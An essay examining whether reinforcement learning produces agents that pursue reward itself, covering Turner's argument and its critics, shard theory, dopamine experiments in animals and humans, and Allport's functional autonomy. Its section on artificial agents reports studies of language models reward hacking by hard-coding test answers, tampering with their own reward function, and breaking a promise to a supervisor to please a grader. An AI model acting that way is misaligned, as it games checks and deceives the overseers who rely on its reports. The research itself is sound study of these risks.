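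Turner first replies that the same argument would imply that people try to maximise the number of copies of their genes, because evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness. People do not do this, so selecting agents for something does not guarantee that they will pursue it.

He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experimental example from 2022, in which a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead.

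Both replies are correct but limited. The comparison with evolution shows that selection for reward need not produce reward optimizers, but it doesn't show that this outcome is rare. Evolution didn't produce creatures that aim at genetic fitness because, for nearly all of its history, no creature had the concept. That explanation doesn't apply to an agent that has the concept of reward. The red-object reply holds only while red objects and reward go together. In the example of the careless grader, the right answer and the rewarded answer differ on one question in twenty, and on those questions training favours the agent that predicts the grader.

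One critic concluded that an agent would learn to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. A more sympathetic commenter replied that the outcome depends on how well they matched in the first cases the agent met. After those cases, the agent might want the task, the reward or both, and once it understands its situation, it may act to protect whatever it wants. Nobody in the exchange could say which of the three was most likely.

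For people, the match is poor because innate circuits that respond to sweetness or smiles also respond to many things besides juice and friends, such as calorie-free sweetened drinks and actors on a screen. If selection for reward worked on people as the critics expect, their aims should drift over a lifetime away from friends and towards whatever triggers the circuits most easily. Some people's aims do drift this way, but many people's don't, which suggests that such selection is at most one influence among several.

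### Agents that plan and agents with critics

Mathematicians have proved that training with some learning algorithms ends with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner discusses value iteration, which computes the value of every situation by passing rewards backwards, step by step, from the situations in which they occur. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would bring a reward of 1,000, and getting there takes 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of setting off is 1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 5.2. If dinner at home is worth 1, the agent should set off for the drug.

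Turner answers that real learners don't meet the conditions of such proofs. To meet them, an agent that learns only from what happens to it would have to try everything, including things that would kill it. But value iteration works from a description of the world, including where the drug is and how rewarding it would be, so the agent doesn't have to try anything. A person who has read about the drug has at least a rough description, so the example is less reassuring about agents that plan than about agents that only form habits.

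Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on artificial intelligence, developed this into the most detailed objection to the essay. He imagines a choice between two levers, where the left one usually gives a reward. A simple network with no memory, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pick the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing the left one. Turner is right about this network, because its habit no longer has anything to do with reward.

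Gwern then replaces it with a recurrent network, which has a memory, and feeds it a record of its past rewards. Training is the same as before, except that the levers occasionally swap. This network learns to respond to a swap by trying the old lever a few more times and then changing to the other, without any further change to its connections. Suppose the better lever gives a reward three times in four and the worse one time in four, and that the chance of a recent swap is 1 per cent. Each failure is three times as likely if the levers have swapped. The odds of a swap are 81 to 99 after four failures and 243 to 99 after five, so a learner whose goal is reward should change levers after the fifth.

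The training method contained no plan and no model of the levers, but it produced an agent that behaves as if it had both. That undermines a restriction Turner added in September 2023, which limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods (those that do not build a model of the world). If a model-free method can produce an agent that tracks reward and plans to get it, then whether a method is model-free does not determine what the agent pursues. Gwern agrees that planning methods can also produce agents that don't pursue reward.

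Experiments support the part of his argument about planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained model-free recurrent networks to forage in simulated arenas. The networks developed structured exploration, memory for food patches and implicit planning, much as insects and rodents do.

However, neither case quite shows an agent that wants the signal. The lever task offers nothing to pursue except payments, so an agent that cares about payments acts the same as one that cares about its own reward signal. In the foraging task, an agent that remembers where food is could be seeking the food rather than the signal. Gwern shows that training can give an agent flexible, reward-sensitive goals and not just a set of habits. Turner's definition raises the further question of whether the agent would choose the signal without the food.

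A related objection concerns the critic in the actor-critic scheme, which gets better at predicting future reward as it trains. If an agent picks the plan its critic scores highest, it seems to be choosing the plan it expects to bring the most reward.

Whether an agent aims at reward depends on which features of a plan its critic responds to. Suppose a woman's critic has learned to add 1 to a plan's score for juice and 2 for a friend's company. Lunch with a friend and a glass of juice scores 3. Having a surgeon's wire stimulate her brain's reward system would bring a reward of 10, but that plan scores 0 because it includes neither juice nor friends. She chooses lunch because her critic, although it learned from reward, does not score plans by the reward they would bring.

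Now suppose she has often expected to enjoy herself and been right, so her critic also adds half a point for each unit of pleasure she expects. If she expects the wire to give 10 units of pleasure, her critic gives it at least 5 points, and she books the operation unless other considerations outweigh this. The actor-critic scheme allows both outcomes. As with the robot's button, the outcome depends on whether something close to the concept of reward was already guiding her when rewards arrived.

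Turner conceded that AIXI would certainly seek reward. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a planner with unlimited computing power that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. He thinks we can infer little from it about agents that learn in practice, and he does not expect reward optimization even from programs that search ahead and score future positions with a trained network. He suggested that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation consists of searching ahead when it chooses an action.

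### Which kind of learner a human is

The restricted version of the essay's argument does not describe people. The monkey recordings suggest that the brain has something like a critic, which a bare policy-gradient learner lacks. People also plan. The woman who hears that the bakery has closed can change her route without first making a wasted trip, and she can think about drugs she has never taken. Turner thought the main lessons would carry over to learners that use a model of the world, but expected the details to affect which values develop.

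One participant in the discussion, who had researched dopamine and decision-making, argued that people do optimise for reward but are bad at it. On this account, a person choosing between plans imagines a few vivid outcomes and roughly averages the reward she predicts for each. She might refuse to enter a machine that would give her perfect experiences for life because the thought of her abandoned family is so painful that it outweighs everything else. If so, people who reason more carefully should be more willing to enter.

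Shard theory explains this refusal as it explains the refusal of the surgeon's wire, so it does not predict that careful reasoning would change her mind. In principle, one could test the two accounts against each other by asking people to think about the machine until the pain of the first thought had faded. Answers to imaginary offers are weak evidence, though, because people may doubt the description or fear that the machine will break down.

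Turner reasoned that concern for reward could become an agent's main goal only if it arose early, and that an agent early in training would not yet know about reward. People likewise learn about the brain's reward system late, if at all. But they think about pleasure much sooner, since small children already talk about what is yummy and fun. The argument is therefore much better at explaining why people do not crave dopamine itself than why so many of their aims have nothing to do with enjoyment.

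### Tests in artificial agents

By 2025, developers had often seen language models cheat, for example by writing code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. Many people called this reward hacking and asked Turner whether it refuted him. He replied that the term covers two different behaviors, finding an unintended way to satisfy a task's specification and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He had predicted only that the signal would not become the main goal, and nearly all of the observed cheating was of the first kind.

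As evidence, Turner cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic study in which researchers tried to lead the company's model Claude, step by step, towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in four thousand. This low rate fits Turner's prediction, but even an action this rare will occur now and then in a long training run. If it brought a large reward each time, those few cases could be enough for the mechanism Turner describes to reinforce it.

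Turner also withdrew part of his original case. Language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, called pretraining, before they begin reinforcement learning, so they already have the concept of reward. They may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever machines always want it. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He has said he would count himself wrong if a trained system, in varied situations, chose more reward over the completed task more than 70 per cent of the time and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

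Højmark and colleagues devised a test for a broader tendency. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

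The models were saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. At an early stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. At a late stage the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of these beliefs had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Across a set of coding tests, the later models also sided with the grader more often, even on trivial matters such as which style of quotation mark to use. When the documents set other authorities against each other and left out the grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

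In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points, while the original model shifted by 33.

These results rule out a sweeping version of the claim, that reinforcement learning leaves an agent indifferent to what is rewarded, but they do not show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A model that breaks its promise in order to finish the coding task gets both the reward and the completed task, so it never has to choose between them. Højmark and colleagues add that their method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other goal.

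*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A single attempt on one model can't overturn the results for o3, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of training.

The variety of training tasks may be one of those details. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which each task strengthens its own specialised behaviour, while every task strengthens the habit of thinking about reward. In the model, training on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks makes that habit dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022, writing that if an agent were taught to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its thoughts about reward. Apollo Research's *Toward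 a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) sets out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could show whether variety has the same effect outside a toy model.

If varied training does favour reward-seeking, people should be especially likely to seek reward, because few training regimes are as varied as a human childhood. But the analogy is loose, because the habit that spreads in these models is reasoning about a grader, which is separate from the model and has preferences that the model has read about. The closest human equivalent is a pupil who works out what her examiner likes and writes that. Her essay would not be evidence that she is pursuing a signal from her own hypothalamus. She may want the grade, her parents' approval or a place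 at university, and she could have learned to value each of those.

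## What the dopamine evidence supports and where it is overread

Experiments on language models can test general claims about reinforcement learning, but they cannot settle how people come to value things. The most direct evidence on that comes from studies of dopamine, mostly in rats, mice and monkeys. Getting from those studies to human values takes four premises:

1. Dopamine carries a reward prediction error.
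2. That error causes learning.
3. The learning produces a value function.
4. That value function is what the animal or person cares about.

The view that a person's values are her critic's estimates depends on all four claims. Shard theory depends only on the first two, or something close to them. It replaces the third with the claim that reward strengthens circuits that influence decisions, and the fourth with the claim that those circuits are the person's values.

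Pope and Turner's essay has an appendix of evidence for its assumptions about the brain, including the assumption that the brain learns by reinforcement. Evidence for that assumption supports the first two premises but has no bearing on the step from learning to caring. Defenders of the theory accept that it would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, but someone can accept that the brain does and still reject the theory. In the discussion of *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a commenter who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience judged the theory right about how artificial networks learn from reward and wrong about how humans learn.

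### Whether dopamine carries the error

Schultz's laboratory found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly and fired less when expected juice did not come. Both findings have held up well. Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The resemblance is clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens.

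Evidence from healthy people is newer. In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine in the lining of the nose while volunteers learned to expect a drink or, in an economic game, money. In both tasks, the largest bursts moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it. When the researchers changed the amount or timing of the money without warning, the pattern soon adjusted. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* reports that a brief electrical response to good news, recorded from the scalp, also moves from the news to the cue before it.

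The result with money is useful because genes can't encode a detector for money, so the volunteers must have learned its worth. But the measurements were taken in the nose rather than the striatum, so they don't show what the neurons that guide decisions receive.

Dopamine also carries information besides the prediction error. In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026) recorded dopamine at 37 sites in the striatum of two monkeys. The monkeys had to look at a target whose position indicated whether a large or small drink would follow. At 22 of the sites, the response to the target correlated with the prediction error. The same brief responses also varied with how well the monkey was performing over stretches of tens of trials. In the caudate nucleus, part of the upper striatum, dopamine was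 higher during good stretches at 12 of 16 sites. The relationship nearly always remained after the researchers statistically removed the prediction error's contribution. Dopamine was also more strongly related to performance on upcoming trials than on recent ones, which suggests something closer to motivation than to a record of reward.

In 2013, researchers found another deviation. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should be near zero. Dudhabhate and Costa think the temporal-difference rule can be reconciled with this finding, because it can produce such a climb if estimated value rises ever more steeply towards the goal. They also caution that dopamine mostly fits the simple rule in tasks that the rule can solve, and that the misfits appear when animals do something more complicated. Making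 a friend or adopting a principle is much more complicated than waiting for juice, so the simple rule may fit dopamine poorly in those cases too.

The first premise is therefore true of many dopamine neurons in many tasks, but it does not describe everything dopamine does. This would undermine a theory of human values that required the premise to cover all dopamine activity, but neither shard theory nor the critic version requires that.

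### Lasers and blocked cues

Dopamine would also correlate with prediction errors if it merely accompanied learning that the brain did by some other means. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this possibility with blocking, in which an established cue prevents learning about a new one. If learning fails because dopamine neurons do not fire a burst, triggering one artificially should restore learning.

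One experiment used optogenetics, which makes genetically modified neurons fire in response to laser light, to activate dopamine neurons in rats. The rats first learned that a sound meant they could get sucrose from a port. Next, a light cue accompanied the sound, and the same sucrose followed. In the experimental group, a one-second train of laser pulses activated the dopamine neurons as the sucrose arrived. One control group received the same pulses between trials. Another received them with the sucrose but lacked the gene needed for the laser to activate the neurons.

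The researchers then presented the light alone. On the first test trial, rats in the experimental group spent more time in the port than rats in either control group. The effect was brief, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

A second experiment used the same method to test extinction. Rats that had learned to expect sucrose after a sound now received water instead, which should make dopamine dip and teach them to stop going to the port. Control rats soon lost interest, but rats that received laser pulses with the water kept returning. The next day, with the laser off, they still reached the port sooner than the controls, but they no longer spent more time there. Other researchers have silenced dopamine neurons, and Dudhabhate and Costa report that this has the effect of a negative prediction error.

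These experiments are strong evidence for the second premise. One of Steinberg and colleagues' checks also bears on values. The rats might have learned about the light only because the laser made the sucrose better, so the researchers offered two flavours that the rats liked equally and stimulated the dopamine neurons while they drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour. So the bursts could train rats to seek sucrose without making a flavour worth more to them, at least judging by which flavour they chose.

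Stimulation can change choices, though. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw one picture before juice and another before juice plus stimulation. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the second picture. The picture came before the dopamine burst, while the flavour came with it, so one would expect this difference if dopamine teaches an animal about what came before.

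What the animal learns is harder to establish, because two kinds of learning can produce the same behaviour. A rat that goes to the port when the light comes on may have a high cached value for the light, or it may want sucrose and have learned that sucrose follows the light.

Several later experiments favour the second interpretation. Keiflin et al. (2019) found that activating dopamine neurons helps animals learn which reward is coming, including its sensory features. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The cues did not acquire value, but the rats associated them with whatever came next, whether a reward or another neutral cue.

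Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, reversed the usual order by presenting the reward before the cue. Animals trained this way learn that the cue goes with that particular reward, and also that the reward is not about to come. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue, the animals learned neither. A dopamine signal that was only a single number, rising when things go well, could not easily produce both kinds of learning at once.

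If dopamine trains knowledge of this kind, we still need a separate explanation for why the animal wants the sucrose that the light predicts. The desire might come from an innate response to sugar or from something the animal has learned, and the laser experiments do not show which.

### Errors about cues that mean nothing

Costa and colleagues removed reward from the first stage of learning. They recorded dopamine in 14 rats while presenting pairs of neutral cues, in which A always came before B and C before D. No food followed any of the cues.

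At first, every cue produced a burst of dopamine, and the bursts shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine responded only to novelty. But the responses to B and D, which followed A and C respectively, shrank faster and further than the responses to A and C. In five more rats, the researchers reversed the order after training, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, and those to A and C began to shrink. In another six rats, they swapped the pairings, so that A led to D and C to B. The dopamine response to B and D rose again, even though both cues were familiar and still came second, so the rats' brains had evidently been predicting which specific cue would come next.

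Next, B was followed by food and D was not. In a final test, rats with an intact orbitofrontal cortex checked the food port more during A than during C, although neither had ever led directly to food. They could work out that A leads to B and B leads to food, which is model-based evaluation. The dopamine signals appeared while the rats were learning the link from A to B.

Costa and colleagues point out that animals will not work for cues trained in this way, which counts against one defense of the standard account, that new cues have value because they might be informative. If A and C had been rewarding in themselves, the response to them should also have grown with training, as it did for the cue that led to food. A stronger objection is that A and C produced similar amounts of dopamine in the six intact rats in the final test, even though the rats treated them differently. Costa and colleagues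 had not expected this. Their recordings also cannot show causation, although they cite earlier laser experiments in which dopamine activity was necessary and sufficient for learning about pairs of neutral cues.

*Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (2022) points to the same conclusion. Mice that have encountered a cue many times with no consequences are slower to learn later that it predicts something. Raising or lowering the dopamine response during those early exposures made the later learning worse or better.

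The view that human values are the critic's estimates faces a serious complication if some dopamine errors contain no reward. In the textbook account, the critic learns from errors measured in units of reward. If dopamine also carries other kinds of error, then finding that it trains a part of the brain is no longer evidence that this part stores values, because it may store a map of the environment instead.

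This evidence is less of a problem for shard theory, which never claimed that people value a stored score. But shard theory does separate learning by prediction from learning by reinforcement, and a general-purpose error signal blurs that division. Such a signal also complicates the juice example, in which a dopamine burst strengthens whatever the baby did just before. If a surprising but worthless noise also produces a burst, then something else, which the recordings do not identify, must determine why the baby learns to repeat what led to the juice but not what preceded the noise.

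### Errors about one's own actions

Repetition can also train an animal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) played mice a burst of tones and rewarded them for going to the correct port, left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and the tail of the striatum.

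In the ventral striatum, dopamine tracked reward as usual. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and reward made little difference. This response shrank with training, even after the researchers accounted for changes in how the mice moved. When they replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn produced a larger response. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on the response in the tail.

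Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. In the simplest version, the error for a left turn is 1 − H, where H is the strength of the prediction that this sound leads to a left turn. With a learning rate of 0.5, H goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. These are the same numbers as for the tone and the juice, but here the 1 means that the mouse turned left, whether or not that was a good choice.

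The signal matters for learning. Mice without dopamine input to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than controls and never became as accurate. Stimulating dopamine there as a mouse made its choice made it more likely to repeat that choice when it heard the same sound again. Stimulation in the ventral striatum at the same moment had no such effect.

On its own, a system like this would entrench whatever the animal happened to do first. The researchers' simulations confirm that it cannot learn which choice is rewarded. Reward prediction errors must first select the action, and the other signal then makes it stable.

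A man might start phoning his sister on Sundays because he enjoys the calls. Twenty years later, he may call partly because he has done it for so long. Under the critic version of the claim, that influence is not a value, because it contains no estimate of how good the call will be. Under the circuit version it is a value, because it is learned and a particular context triggers it.

That fits shard theory better than it fits the critic version, but imperfectly. Shard theory attributes these circuits to past rewards, and here repetition also helped form them. The habit of taking the left-hand staircase raises another difficulty. The more that learning without value contributes to behaviour, the less safely one can infer from a learned influence on a man's decisions that he cares about what it makes him do. The Sunday routine therefore doesn't show that he cares about his sister, though he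 may well.

### Learning backwards from reward

All of these proposals keep the idea of a prediction error, but *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different account. In its model, ANCCR, an animal that gets something important looks back for what might have caused it. According to *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, the model compares how strongly a cue lingers in memory when reward arrives with how strongly it lingers at other times. A cue that is unusually fresh in memory when rewards arrive becomes a candidate cause.

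To act, the animal needs to know how often reward follows the cue, which is a different quantity from how often the cue precedes reward. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a bell rings 100 times and food arrives ten times, always after a bell. The first term on the right is 1, because every reward followed a bell. There are a tenth as many rewards as bells, so the chance of food after a bell is 0.1. If the food then stops permanently, the ratio of rewards to bells falls to zero and the animal stops responding. But the stored value stays at 1, because the model updates it only when food arrives.

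This leads to the odd prediction that hearing the bell without food should leave the memory intact, while getting food without the bell should erase it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in mice. Two tones, A and B, were each followed by sucrose half the time. One group then heard A without sucrose until the mice stopped licking in anticipation. Another group had the same training with A, but still got sucrose after B on trials in between. The researchers then stopped rewarding B as well, before restoring the original arrangement.

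The first group resumed licking to A within a few trials. The second group relearned about as slowly as it had first learned, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned. Both groups had heard A with no reward after it, but only the second had also received sucrose without hearing A first.

When the researchers suppressed dopamine for five seconds after each of those rewards, the mice kept their memory of A. They drank the sucrose just as before, which is further evidence that the dopamine did something other than make it worth drinking.

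A temporal-difference theorist might suppose that the first group attributed the missing rewards to a new hidden context and retained A's old value. Jeong and colleagues tested this by finishing the unrewarded A sessions first and giving the B rewards only on later days. If the theory were right, the old value should have been preserved by then, but the mice still relearned A slowly.

ANCCR also predicts that animals should learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer. If rewards come ten times further apart, an animal should need about a tenth as many to learn, so learning should take about the same total time. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that learning scales this way. The simple temporal-difference rule does not predict this because its learning rate is fixed.

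*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) offers the best defense of temporal-difference learning. In its task, a cue predicted reward, and mice then began to receive extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, anticipatory licking and dopamine responses to the original cue both fell. When another cue signaled the extra rewards, neither changed. A traditional measure of contingency, which compares how often reward comes with and without the original cue, should fall in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. ANCCR also failed to fit the results.

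Temporal-difference learning could fit these results if the model represented the time between trials suitably. Unannounced rewards give the waiting period value. If the cue is worth 1 and the wait before it comes to be worth 0.4, the prediction error when the cue arrives falls from 1 to 0.6.

So each theory explains an experiment that its rival explains poorly. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon it. The second premise survives either way, because dopamine at the time of reward controls learning in ANCCR too. The third premise depends much more on the outcome. Under ANCCR, an animal stores a record of what has come before rewards and works out its expectations from that record. The theory has no equivalent of V(cue), a ready-made value attached to the cue.

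If ANCCR is right, it would weaken the critic version of the claim most, but its implications for shard theory are mixed. In ANCCR, a cue influences behaviour only through the reward the animal predicts from it. That influence drops to zero when the overall rate of reward does. This fits the view that people keep seeking what their innate circuits reward better than the view that learned circuits take over.

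### Whether neurons that track value encode it

Even if the temporal-difference account is correct, the third premise still needs evidence that the brain stores values. Researchers have found many neurons whose firing rises with the worth of what an animal is about to get, but Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that this evidence is weaker than it appears. They use "value" to mean an item's worth as a single number on a scale common to all goods, from oranges to cars.

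Almost anything that affects choice will correlate with value in this sense. Animals pay more attention to better options, move towards them more vigorously and learn more from them, and a neuron involved in any of these processes will fire more for a better option. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex do fire more as value rises, but others fire less, and most show no relationship with it. If each neuron responded only to a particular juice or picture, some would still appear to track value by chance in an experiment with three or four options.

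Another problem is that neurons' responses to an option can depend on what else is available. In a well-known recording from 1999, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. This looks more like a preference than a value, because a preference is supposed to result from comparing values that already exist.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, then two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same activity as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had run this test. Another check would be to change an animal's preference without changing what it gets, for instance by drawing its attention to one option, and see whether the activity of the supposed value neurons stays the same. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex is known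 to change with such preferences.

Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn policies directly. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, an actor trained by a critic might end up always choosing the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. That choice earns the most juice possible, yet the worst action and one of the two best have the same weight. In an experiment by Li and Daw, which Hayden and Niv cite in support, people chose between two options and then saw the results of both. Their choices and brain activity suggested that they adjusted their weights for the two options in opposite directions, as they would if they were learning which option to prefer rather than what each was worth.

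Hayden and Niv's case for policies can be answered in several ways. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it may have to rescale values to suit the options on offer. Some studies have also found neural responses that stay fairly stable across contexts. Hayden and Niv count the effect of an irrelevant third option on people's choices as evidence for policies, but models that calculate values and then rescale them can explain it too. The actor in their example also learns from a critic, which does store values. Hayden and Niv accept this, and say they are disputing the worth assigned to single items, not the critic's sum of future rewards. They also allow that the brain can calculate values when it needs to.

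Their case therefore doesn't rule out the critic, but makes it a less promising place to look for human values. A critic of this kind estimates how well things are going, and need not represent friendship or honesty separately. It is also unclear how directly its estimates govern behaviour. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* uses data from an experiment with unannounced extra rewards to argue that the dopamine burst at a cue drives an animal's response as well as adjusting its expectations.

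Direct policy learning supports the circuit version, since it is close to what shard theory describes. But the four actions and their weights show that the strength of a creature's tendency toward something can be a poor guide to how much that thing is worth, even to the creature itself. This makes it risky to infer a person's values from her circuits.

### From a stored value to caring

A perfect recording of a monkey's value function would not show that the monkey cares about it. Experimenters measure licks, choices and time spent in a port, but a rat could go to the port because it has a high cached value for the light, because it has an ingrained habit of going there, or because it wants sucrose. In most of these tasks, the cue, the food and the reward signal also arrive within seconds of each other, so an animal pursuing any one of them gets the other two.

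To separate them, an experimenter would have to offer a rat a choice between getting sucrose and merely having a high estimate of the sucrose to come, and no one knows how to present that choice to a rat. People understand it easily, and Pope's point about brain surgery was that they would refuse the high estimate alone. Shard theory replaces the fourth premise with a definition, which no dopamine recording could confirm or refute.

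Some experiments with people bear on the fourth premise, although they concern small sums of money and minor preferences. In one by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, and separately which of two others was less likely to lose. Suppose the worse winning option gains a coin a quarter of the time, and the better losing option loses a coin a quarter of the time. Given a choice like this, participants tended to pick the losing option, even though the winning one is worth half a coin more per choice on average.

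Hayden and Niv attribute this to policy learning. The losing option had been the right choice in its pair, so people had learned to choose it. A learner that stored values relative to each pair's average would make the same mistake. The winning pair averages half a coin, so its worse option scores −0.25, while the losing pair averages minus half a coin, so its better option scores +0.25.

On either explanation, people followed something they had learned from reward, and it led them away from what they were presumably trying to get. If they switched as soon as someone showed them the odds, it would be strange to say that they valued the learned score or the learned tendency rather than the money. A defender of shard theory could answer that the odds had triggered a different shard, one concerned with money, but that answer identifies the value by what the shard is concerned with, not by how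 reward shaped the circuit.

There is also evidence that people often have no stored value to consult. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people give inconsistent answers when asked about their preferences in different ways, and concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them. Directing a person's attention to an option, or getting her to choose it once, can also make her like it more. These findings may not extend to what people care about most, since people don't usually decide how much they care about their children the way they choose a brand of tuna in a shop.

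## Whether a learned value outlasts the reward that built it

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives become independent of the needs that first produced them, which he called functional autonomy. He gave the example of a man who goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea though he no longer needs it. Such motives grow out of earlier needs as a tree grows from a seed, but the seed no longer nourishes the tree.

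Shard theory depends on learned values outlasting, to some extent, the reward that built them. If the learned circuits soon faded without fresh reward, the innate reward signal would still control a person's values, but with a delay.

### Allport's case for independent motives

Allport argued against psychologists who traced every adult interest to a short list of instincts. William McDougall, for example, derived both a mother's care and a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport thought this absurd, and replied mostly with everyday cases. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when it would pay better. A young mother first looks after an unwanted baby because she fears the law and the neighbours. She comes to love him, and stands by him when he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings.

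He also cited experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept performing it when full. Others that knew a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. In a third experiment, a researcher made rats scratch and clean their ears by twice coating the ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements.

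These experiments show that behaviour can continue for a while after its original cause is gone. As Allport acknowledged, the last experiment did not establish whether the scratching was permanent. The everyday cases are weaker evidence, because nobody measured what rewards the people were still getting. A baby's smile may trigger innate reward in his mother whatever her reasons for looking after him, so we would expect the same devotion whether her motive is functionally autonomous or still sustained by unnoticed reward.

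McDougall had already raised an objection to theories of this kind. If practice turned means into ends, the skills people practise most, such as walking and getting dressed, should become their strongest motives. Allport conceded that perfected skills seldom motivate anyone, and limited his principle to skills and interests that are still developing. A scholar never runs out of problems and a craftsman's skill is never perfect, so their interest is continually renewed. This answers McDougall but somewhat weakens the claim of independence, since someone who is still improving may also still be getting rewards for it.

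### Working for a cue after its food has turned bad

The psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, puts Allport's question in reinforcement learning terms. He supposes that people plan with two kinds of knowledge: beliefs about which outcomes will follow from an action, and a number for how desirable each outcome is. He calls these numbers the reward function, although they describe what the person wants and not what her innate circuits respond to. An outcome with a positive number of its own is an end, while one whose own number is zero can still be useful as a means. An acquired incentive is an outcome that began at zero and gained a number through learning.

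In an example based on Rigoli's, a woman believes that opening the fridge will get her a chocolate bar nine times in ten. Chocolate is worth 10 to her and the sight of the open fridge is worth nothing, so opening it is worth 9. If food poisoning then puts her off chocolate completely, opening the fridge is worth nothing. But suppose that years of getting chocolate from the fridge had given the sight of it open a value of 2 of its own. Opening it would still be worth 2 after the food poisoning, even though she no longer wants the chocolate.

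Psychologists have tested this in rats using conditioned reinforcement. In the standard procedure, a light comes on before food arrives, over many trials. Later the rats get a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and they press it repeatedly. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer, a once-neutral cue that animals will work for because it was paired with primary reward. This does not yet show that the rats value the light for itself, since they may press because they expect it to bring food.

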